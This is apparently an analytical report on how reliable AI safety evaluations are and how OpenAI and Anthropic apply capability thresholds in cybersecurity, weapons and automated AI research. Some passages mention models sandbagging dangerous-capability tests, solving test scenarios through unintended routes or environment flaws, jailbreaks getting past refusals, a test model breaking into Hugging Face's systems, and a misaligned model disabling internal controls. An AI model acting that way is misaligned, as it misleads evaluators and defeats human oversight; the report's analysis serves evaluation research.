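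Scores also vary from run to run on tests in which a model works through a long task with tools. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran each set-up ten times, and its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even at temperature zero, which in theory removes randomness. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their power analysis implies that an evaluator needs about 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain.

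An average over runs can also understate what a persistent attacker could do. One model in the experiment solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% figure matters most for an attacker who can retry easily and recognise success.

### Prompts, tools, budgets and graders

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered benchmark questions with typos, stray characters, extra context and paraphrasing, without changing the correct answers. Averaged over the most damaging change in each category, the loss was 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.1 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. A single change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases.

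Some of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and found much less variation when another model graded the answers than when software looked for an exact match. Scoring does not fully explain the Brittlebench results, in which typos and spacing errors reduced the performance of both commercial models the most. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats prompt sensitivity in safety tests as a concern that still needs testing, because the evidence comes from general benchmarks.

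Studies disagree about how much test scores depend on the scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. But Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three popular scaffolds and found that, on 45 hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one, though the difference reached 8 to 14 points in a few pairings of model and scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 0.3% of the variation in outcomes to the scaffold and 32% to the task.

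These last two studies compared scaffolds that already worked well. Liu and Han also cite an experiment in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A developer probably gains little by choosing among good scaffolds, but a badly connected one could hide most of a model's ability.

The computation budget, usually set in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), can matter as much. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six models with far larger budgets than usual. Scores rose by about 12 points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but barely moved on SWE-Bench Pro or on HealthBench, a medical test. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it rests on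 only 12 problems.

Token budgets have a large effect on hacking results. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks were solved only when models had at least 10 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability from roughly 2 hours of a skilled person's work to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so a developer that tests every generation with the same token budget may underestimate each one by more than the last.

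When a language model grades a test, adding questions shrinks the reported error bar but does not remove the grader's bias. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that in applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small because they ignored the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions, so the true uncertainty was about two to three times as large.

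### How strongly benchmark scores move together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In *benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Researchers also study how much of the variation in models' scores a single number can capture. One such number is the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation among models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calculates it from Epoch's own database, and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) calculates it from a public leaderboard captured in July 2026. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses a small set of older benchmarks,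 and *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) uses tests of how well models understand the physical world. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses factor analysis, a related method for inferring hidden abilities from the scores.

| Analysis | Models and benchmarks | Variance explained by one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
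| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* | 12 physical-AI benchmarks | 55% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores on benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |

The shares depend heavily on which models and benchmarks the researchers include. Even *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which has the highest share, reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a hard knowledge test outside its core set of five. Release dates also matter, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the main factor's share of the variance the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to be sure that it fell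 at all.

Epoch AI uses this shared dimension to combine 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Its staff are unsure why the dimension exists. A single underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may work on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Epoch found some evidence for the second explanation in a weaker, only borderline significant component that it named "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models tended to be good at tasks involving tools and worse at vision and advanced mathematics.

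If the second explanation is right, a general index would give little warning of a model that is exceptional only at biology. General science tests can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. *FUSE* (2026), a set of tests for chemical and biological risks, concludes that general scientific proficiency overstates knowledge of specific hazards. A general index is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models need closer testing, but a poor substitute for tests of each danger.

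### Correlated ability and correlated error

These percentages describe how scores vary from one model to another, largely because some models really are more able. They are different from the correlation r used to compare the combining rules, which applies only to the errors that remain once a model's true ability is fixed.

The correlation between two tests' scores can differ greatly from the correlation between their errors. Suppose two tests measure the same ability, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 20 points, the scores correlate at 400 / (400 + 25) = 0.94, even though the errors are uncorrelated. Among models of similar ability, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the scores correlate at only 9 / (9 + 25) = 0.26. A developer who mistook 0.94 for the correlation between errors would wrongly conclude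 that the second test added almost no information.

More sophisticated statistics only partly solve this problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that factor models include a separate error term for each benchmark, whereas principal component analysis mixes that error into its estimate of ability. Neither method can distinguish low ability from an error that lowers all of a model's scores.

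To estimate r, evaluators would have to hold the model fixed and vary the prompts, tools, budget and graders across several tests. The budget experiment by McFadyen and colleagues comes close to this. A small budget lowered scores on several benchmarks, but by very different amounts, which suggests a correlation between 0 and 1 for that source of error. Random variation between runs should be nearly independent from test to test. For the tests that trigger safeguards, a developer would have to assume a range of values for r and check whether its rule works across that range.

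### Causes that affect every test

Weak elicitation is the most general shared cause of low scores across tests. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance through prompting, tools, extra training and a sufficient budget. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to match the effort a realistic attacker would make, and to leave a margin because outsiders often find better techniques within months of a release.

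Refusals also lower scores when evaluators count them as failures. A model may be able to explain a dangerous step but refuse to, and an attacker may then get the answer with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the refusal. Some developers therefore keep a version with fewer safety restrictions for testing, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites evidence that leading models can underperform on dangerous-capability tests while scoring normally on general benchmarks, so normal general scores do not rule out sandbagging.

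Weak elicitation, refusals and sandbagging can each lower all of a model's test scores at once, so even an any-one trigger can miss many dangerous models. Suppose one of them lowers all three of Heron's scores by one standard deviation of their error, and the remaining errors are independent. Each test then misses 56% of dangerous models instead of 20%. The any-one trigger misses 18% instead of 0.8%, and the all-of trigger misses 92%. If the scores fall by two standard deviations, the any-one trigger misses 67%, and it still misses 45% with six tests instead of three. Evaluators can address this by fixing the elicitation or adding a test without the same flaw.

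A drop of one standard deviation would also cut the trigger's false-alarm rate from 27% to about 3%, so a developer that saw few false alarms might conclude that its tests had become more accurate.

Leaked questions usually raise scores, because a model may have seen the answers in training or may find them during the test. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from the internet. They discarded those runs and cut off access. A leak across several tests makes an any-one trigger more likely to give a false alarm. It can also make an all-of trigger fire wrongly, because the tests no longer provide independent checks on one another.

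A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them. Zhu cites a review of sixty benchmarks that found nearly half were saturated and that older ones were more likely to be saturated. AISI had this problem with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite. The longest task would take a person 12 hours, so AISI could not say with much precision how far beyond 12 hours the models' abilities extended.

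The effect of saturation on a trigger depends on how the test's threshold is defined. If the threshold is an absolute score, every new model crosses it, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. An any-one trigger that includes the test always fires, while an all-of trigger effectively has one fewer condition. If the threshold is an improvement over an older model that already scored 98%, no new model can cross it, however dangerous. Several saturated tests of this kind would all miss the same dangerous model.

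### Why the real error rates are unknown

To measure misses and false alarms, evaluators need a group of models they know are dangerous and a group they know are harmless. They have no agreed way to assemble either group.

Even to show with 95% confidence that a rule misses fewer than 5% of dangerous models, evaluators would have to test it on at least 59 dangerous models and find that it catches all of them, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. This calculation assumes that the models are independent of one another. Successive versions from a handful of companies are not independent, and a result for one generation may not hold for the next.

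Waiting for real harm would not show how often tests miss dangerous models either, because a dangerous model causes no catastrophe if nobody misuses it or if its safeguards work. People do sometimes discover mistakes after release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a publicly released system that was found to give bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code. But people find such mistakes only if they look in the right place, so counting them cannot give a miss rate.

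Evaluators' substitute tasks are also only weakly linked to real harm. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that higher accuracy on its multiple-choice test of chemical knowledge does not by itself demonstrate an operational weapons capability. Low scores are hard to rely on too, partly because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, results depend heavily on the chosen examples and prompts.

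End-to-end threat simulations, which novices attempt with and without the model, are the closest available thing to a reference standard. The Frontier Model Forum describes them as extremely resource-intensive. Participants' success may overstate the danger, because organisers provide a clear goal, a laboratory and materials that a real attacker might lack. But when there are few participants, chance can also hide a real effect. The Forum also says that developers have no established method for converting the results into a level of real-world risk.

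Developers could still use simulations to check cheaper tests, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests. If they ran both on enough models, they could estimate how often the quiz and the simulation disagree, and whether several cheaper tests tend to be wrong about the same models. These error rates would be relative to the simulation, so they would not include mistakes the simulation shares with the cheaper tests.

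## OpenAI's cybersecurity levels

A combining rule matters most when a model scores close to a threshold, and OpenAI has had several such cases in cybersecurity. It decided them under a single policy that contains any-one triggers, an all-of trigger and a final human judgement.

### Several rules in one policy

OpenAI first published its frontier safety framework in December 2023. The April 2025 version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI dropped the terms "low" and "medium" because they had not affected how it ran the policy. Each area has its own safeguards, so a model that is High in one area triggers that area's duties regardless of its level in the others.

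OpenAI classifies a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. The model could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in real operations. Either capability is enough, and OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before release.

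The Critical level also has two routes. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's duty is much heavier at this level, because it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

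An any-one trigger covers only the dangers on its list. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, calls the High threshold vague and notes that models might greatly strengthen human attackers before automating anything.

For each area, OpenAI runs automated tests and sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a level. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews the results along with any other evidence. It can conclude that the model has or has not reached the level, or ask for deeper study. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation.

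The framework leaves open whether a model must cross one indicative threshold or all of them. OpenAI supplied a rule later in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that every past incident of severe harm through either High route required skill at finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI associates three tests with these skills and calls excelling on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High.

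| Test | What the model does | How OpenAI scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag (CTF) | Solves professional-level security puzzles | Success at least once in 12 attempts |
| CVE-Bench | Finds and exploits real flaws in web applications | Average success on a single attempt |
| Cyber Range | Carries out a multi-step operation in an emulated network | Share of scenarios with at least one success in 16 attempts |

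A model can therefore meet the definition of High by either route, but the tests require all three skills. The definition and the tests are compatible if both routes need all three. But OpenAI inferred the skills from past incidents. An attacker who can rerun a model cheaply may need less consistency than earlier attackers did, provided nobody notices the failed attempts.

OpenAI applies four rules to a Cyber Range result before making a designation. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, and every scenario counts equally toward the score. That score and the scores on the other two tests must all reach their thresholds, and the advisory group then weighs all the evidence.

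OpenAI says strong results on these tests are insufficient because each test leaves something out. The CTF puzzles cover isolated skills, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the Cyber Range networks have no defenders who might notice and stop an attack.

### Two models below High and one above

OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November 2025. It scored 76% on a CTF exercise on which GPT-5 had scored 27% in August, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI still found that the model fell short of the company's thresholds on both the CTF puzzles and CVE-Bench. It argued that even occasional mistakes, if they form a pattern, are incompatible with large-scale attacks. The advisory group agreed that the model was not High, but recommended making the tests harder, working faster on safeguards, and examining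 whether to consider routes to harm beyond the two in the framework.

The security firm Irregular also tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found no improvement over GPT-5. The model solved 9 of Irregular's 17 medium challenges and none of its 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 and 1. Irregular had not made full use of compaction, which lets the model keep working after it has filled its context window (the text it can handle at once). Weak elicitation may therefore explain some of the disagreement with OpenAI's results.

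In December, Axios reported that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex and again decided against rating it High. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) attributes this decision to a lack of consistency.

The designation changed in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model to pass the "canary thresholds" on all three tests. Above these warning levels, OpenAI can no longer rule out High. The company had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but treated it as High as a precaution.

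This is a rule-out standard, but it helps only after a model has passed all three tests. A model that passes two convincingly and narrowly fails the third does not get the strict treatment, although the evidence about it may be almost as worrying.

The High designation burdened users. OpenAI monitored conversations, sent some risky requests to a weaker model, and required people who often used the riskier functions to verify their identity. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 37% of the user prompts that its monitor flagged were harmful or high-risk.

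In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86% on simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But it did slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex at finding and exploiting flaws, and it solved none of the challenges in the test of multi-stage operations. If OpenAI had included the multi-stage test among its necessary conditions, GPT-5.3-Codex would not have counted as High. The outcome of an all-of trigger therefore depends heavily on which tests the developer includes.

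### A gap of one task

GPT-5.3-Codex only matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the CTF puzzles, so the new designation must rest on CVE-Bench, Cyber Range or both.

On CVE-Bench the score rose from 87% to 90%. OpenAI ran each of the 34 tasks three times, so successes rose from about 89 to about 92 out of 102 attempts, a difference equivalent to one task's three runs. If the attempts were independent, the standard error would be about 3 points for each score and about 4.5 points for the difference. But runs of the same task tend to agree, and if they always did, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 7.7 points when generalising beyond these 34 tasks. The rise is well within sampling error, and OpenAI describes the two performances as comparable.

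If 87% fell short of the threshold, 90% reached it, and OpenAI did not change it in between, the threshold is above 87% and no higher than 90%. If it is 88.5% and the attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 90% would miss it about 32% of the time, and one with a true rate of 87% would reach it about 31% of the time.

Under an all-of trigger, one such unlucky failure prevents the designation. Even if the 90% model were certain to pass the CTF puzzles and Cyber Range, it would still not be designated about one time in three.

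OpenAI could allow for this noise by lowering the threshold. A model whose true rate is exactly 88.5% fails half the time. Lowering the threshold by about 5 points would cut that to roughly 5% of the time, but would cause more false alarms. GPT-5.2-Codex, which scored 87%, would then have passed.

The advisory group might also allow for a model failing a test by chance, since its job under the framework includes considering how robust the results are. But if a model must pass every test to be designated High, the group can't give that designation to one that narrowly failed a test. If the December decision wrongly rated a model below High, OpenAI had that model on the market for seven weeks before it first applied its High cyber safeguards to any model.

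### Scenarios that an older model passed

The Cyber Range result is better evidence of a real difference. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of 15 scenarios (53%), and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 (80%). OpenAI had added four of those scenarios since December, so the percentages are hard to compare over time.

| Model | The 11 scenarios used in December | All 15 used in February | Designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 (82%) | 9 (60%) | Not High |
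| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 (73%) | 8 (53%) | Not High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 (91%) | 12 (80%) | Treated as High |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score dropped from 82% to 60% because the unchanged model failed all four new scenarios. Its score on the December set was higher than the score GPT-5.3-Codex passed with in February. A threshold written as a fixed percentage would therefore become stricter whenever OpenAI added hard scenarios.

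The older model also passed two scenarios, Financial Capital and HTTPS Oracle, that both GPT-5.2-Codex and the general-purpose GPT-5.2 Thinking failed. GPT-5.3-Codex passed both. The GPT-5.2 models may have been worse at these tasks, but chance could also produce this pattern. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. Two models with that success rate would get different results on the scenario about half the time.

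GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed, and failed one that GPT-5.2-Codex had passed. If the two models were equally able, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The scenario it failed was Leaked Token, which OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex had solved by an unintended route. The company closed that route before testing GPT-5.3-Codex. Without this scenario, the split is five to none, which would occur about 6% of the time if the models were equally able.

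The numbers are therefore evidence of a real improvement, but they are not conclusive. OpenAI also examined how the model succeeded and found that it had completed one difficult scenario without the hints that earlier models needed. A pass rate does not show this kind of evidence, which is a good reason for the advisory group to look beyond the thresholds.

### Whether passing every test should be enough

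Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews new AI models in detail, objected to the words "not sufficient" when OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Mowshowitz would expect OpenAI to treat a model that excels at every test as at least High, and argued that a developer who disagrees needs harder tests. By Mowshowitz's count, the model scored 76%, 80% and seven out of eight. Mowshowitz argued that either these results should raise the level of concern or the tests were too easy.

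The objection does not quite fit that decision, because OpenAI held that the model had failed two of the tests. The model had not met the necessary condition, so the decision did not depend on whether that condition was also sufficient.

The question arose with GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI in effect did what Mowshowitz had asked. It kept the phrase "necessary but not sufficient" in the system card but treated the model as High once it had passed all three tests. The two are consistent if passing doesn't prove that a model is High but does stop OpenAI from ruling it out. In practice, the tests had become an all-of trigger for the safeguards.

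Mowshowitz and the advisory group both wanted harder tests. With harder tests, an all-of trigger would miss more of the dangerous models unless OpenAI lowered the thresholds to match.

Mowshowitz also argued that a model deserves credit for solving a scenario by an unintended route. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had done this on Leaked Token, and OpenAI marked the result "partial". GPT-5.3-Codex at first completed another scenario through a flaw in the test environment, then failed it after OpenAI fixed the flaw. Counting that success would raise the model's score to 13 out of 15. Real attackers don't care whether a route was intended, so Mowshowitz's approach seems sound for judging danger, unless the flaw would exist only in a test environment.

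### A second condition for safeguards inside the company

High cyber ability also matters before release, because a model that OpenAI uses internally could try to disable the company's controls. For large-scale internal use of any model rated High in cybersecurity, the 2025 framework requires safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend).

When GPT-5.3-Codex became the first such model, OpenAI called this wording ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The framework uses that phrase when describing the risk, but not in the list of safeguards, where High cyber ability alone appears to be enough to require them.

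The clarification turns a single condition into an all-of trigger with two conditions. OpenAI also said it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. An all-of trigger is only as dependable as its worst-measured condition, and the duty may never apply if nobody can establish that condition. OpenAI was already monitoring its internal coding agents and said it was speeding up work on other safeguards, but it acknowledged that its monitoring worked after the fact and would not have met the standard for such safeguards.

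### Astra and the Critical level

In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI later announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

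OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes further delays. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work, a rare published figure for the cost of such a duty.

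On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. It restated the definition of Critical as two conditions, either of which is enough, and did not describe any set of tests that Astra had to pass. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

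That is direct evidence for the first Critical route, although the definition refers to "many" systems and these were two, so OpenAI had to judge how far the results would generalise. A weak CVE-Bench score could offset other findings in the earlier decisions, but no average or all-of condition could offset a finding this serious.

Under the framework's duty to halt development, OpenAI paused only work that did not meet its new controls. It continued or resumed work that did, restarting the large training run on 28 August. It announced the Critical designation and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release in the same post. This can count as compliance, since the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI was writing the Critical standard while deciding whether Astra met it, which gave the company a lot of control over how long the halt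 lasted.

OpenAI released the model that month as GPT-6 Astra, with new safeguards on both the model and its users. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get past its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and warned that the extra checks could interrupt legitimate work.

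The either-or definition seems to have remained in use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both November models are Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the cyber tests under a heading that describes them as "used to inform the assessment", which suggests that OpenAI uses the results to judge the level and doesn't apply a fixed combination of scores. OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

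Outside evidence supports the Critical designation. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes testing the models on an emulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, after specialists had reviewed its security design. Both models solved the test with their cyber safeguards switched off. This bears on the second route to Critical, attacks on well-defended targets, for which OpenAI's September announcement had offered less evidence.

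## Anthropic's thresholds for weapons and automated research

In May 2025, Anthropic made a precautionary decision about weapons under its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI made a similar decision nine months later, when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. The version of Anthropic's policy in force in May 2025 linked capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), an idea borrowed from laboratory biosafety. Until then, every Claude model had run under ASL-2.

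### Claude Opus 4 and the move to ASL-3

Anthropic required the stronger ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports the results of tests for this threshold, mostly in biology, on Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.

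| Test | Level of concern | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial in which people plan how to acquire a weapon | 2.8 times the score of people without the model | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the ability out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
| Virology quiz with images | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above | Above |
| Questions about biological weapons | Beating experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
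| Getting past the screening of DNA orders | A workable design for at least one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Three of four | Not reached |
| Long conversations with biosecurity experts | No fixed line | Substantially more risk at some steps | Some improvement |

The planning trial, the expert conversations and the virology tasks caused much of the concern. In the trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan, which specialists graded. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Every participant still made at least one critical mistake.

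Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to 2.8 to rule the danger out. That was reasonable, because the ratio is very imprecise. If the internet-only group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have reached 2.8, and Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points on each group's average.

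Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 and Opus 4 under ASL-3, although it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic described the ASL-3 release as a precaution that gave it time to refine the safeguards before it needed them. But in the same explanation, it described its policy as requiring stronger safeguards whenever it has not determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. On that reading, ASL-3 was mandatory for Opus 4 once Anthropic could not rule the danger out.

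To meet the new duty, Anthropic added programs called classifiers that scan requests and answers for weapons-related content. These needed a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights.

### Which rule the tests followed

Neither simple trigger would have put the two models at different safety levels. An all-of trigger would have imposed ASL-3 on neither. An any-one trigger would have imposed it on both, because both beat the experts on the virology quiz. It would also have applied ASL-3 to the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts too but had been released by Anthropic under ASL-2.

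Anthropic had not stated a rule that required two threshold crossings. Such a rule would have worked, since Opus 4 also scored above 80% on one virology task, but it is easy to find a rule that fits once the results are known.

The decision on Sonnet 4 looks most like a rule-out standard, but Anthropic did not apply that standard to each test separately. Sonnet 4 scored above the 50% rule-out line on both virology tasks, so neither task ruled the ability out. Anthropic noted instead that Sonnet 4 was below the 80% rule-in line, set the quiz aside as saturated, and concluded that the model had not improved enough on Sonnet 3.7 to need ASL-3.

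In practice, Anthropic's staff considered all the results without assigning fixed weights and used the rule-out standard to settle the remaining doubt. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the final decision. The lack of fixed weights let Anthropic discount a poor test, but an outsider could not have predicted from the scores alone which model would get the safeguards.

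Comparing each model only with the one before it also risks missing a dangerous ability that builds up through small improvements, as Anthropic warned about a different biology test. By February 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had scored 76% on the first virology task and was still under ASL-2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives 80% as the ASL-3 threshold for these tasks, although a score above 50% was originally enough to call for more evidence.

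Anthropic has kept the safeguards on for its strongest models, so the exact threshold matters less. It applied the classifiers to Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners, even though the model's *System Card* (2026) says it is hard to be confident whether a model passes this threshold.

A trigger that fires early does little good if the safeguard has a gap. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. The company also raised its estimate of the risk from known weapons.

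### A nested rule for automated research

Anthropic's other main concern is AI that does AI research. If each model speeds up work on the next, abilities could grow faster than anyone can test them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold that a model can meet in either of two ways:

1. Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
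2. AI progress has doubled in pace, or Anthropic expects it to, and it is plausible that automation is a substantial cause.

This is a nested rule of the form "A, or both B and C". The second branch has further conditions. The pace of progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The cause must also be one that makes even faster progress likely if the trend continues.

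Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI development by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. This is a much higher bar than doubling each researcher's output, because progress also depends on computing power and good ideas become harder to find.

Without the requirement that AI cause the doubling, Anthropic could meet the threshold by hiring more people or buying more chips. But the requirement also makes the second branch more likely to miss a real case. Suppose Anthropic would notice a doubling caused by AI 80% of the time and would correctly identify its cause 60% of the time. If those errors are independent, the branch catches only 48% of such cases.

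### When the cause of a speed-up is disputed

Anthropic applied an earlier wording of this branch to Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmarks into an index adapted from the Epoch Capabilities Index and compares the slope of recent progress with the slope before it. The recent slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on which earlier model marked the start of the recent period, so that choice partly determined whether the pace had doubled. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well, which added to the uncertainty.

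Anthropic accepted that progress had sped up but decided that AI had not caused a doubling. Anthropic gave four reasons:

- Interviews with the people involved indicated that human research had produced the gains, without significant help from AI.
- The slope reflected the work of earlier models, since Mythos Preview had not yet helped to build a successor.
- Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress.
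- Early reports that the model had made major research contributions by itself turned out to be exaggerated.

Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence but the hardest to share, because the research was sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more detail. The public could therefore see the evidence for a speed-up but not the best evidence about its cause, which was what the outcome depended on.

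The second reason means the rule can take effect late. A model's contribution to research shows up in its successors' scores, so a model that doubled the pace might be in use for months before the index showed it. Version 3.4 partly addresses this by counting a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

The productivity argument depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of how much researchers' output affects the pace of progress. Staff reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain, and Anthropic estimated that the gain would have to be about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold, to double that pace. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' output, this estimate implies a power of ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 30%. If the power were 0.5, the same gain would double the pace. Anthropic said it was less confident in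 its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

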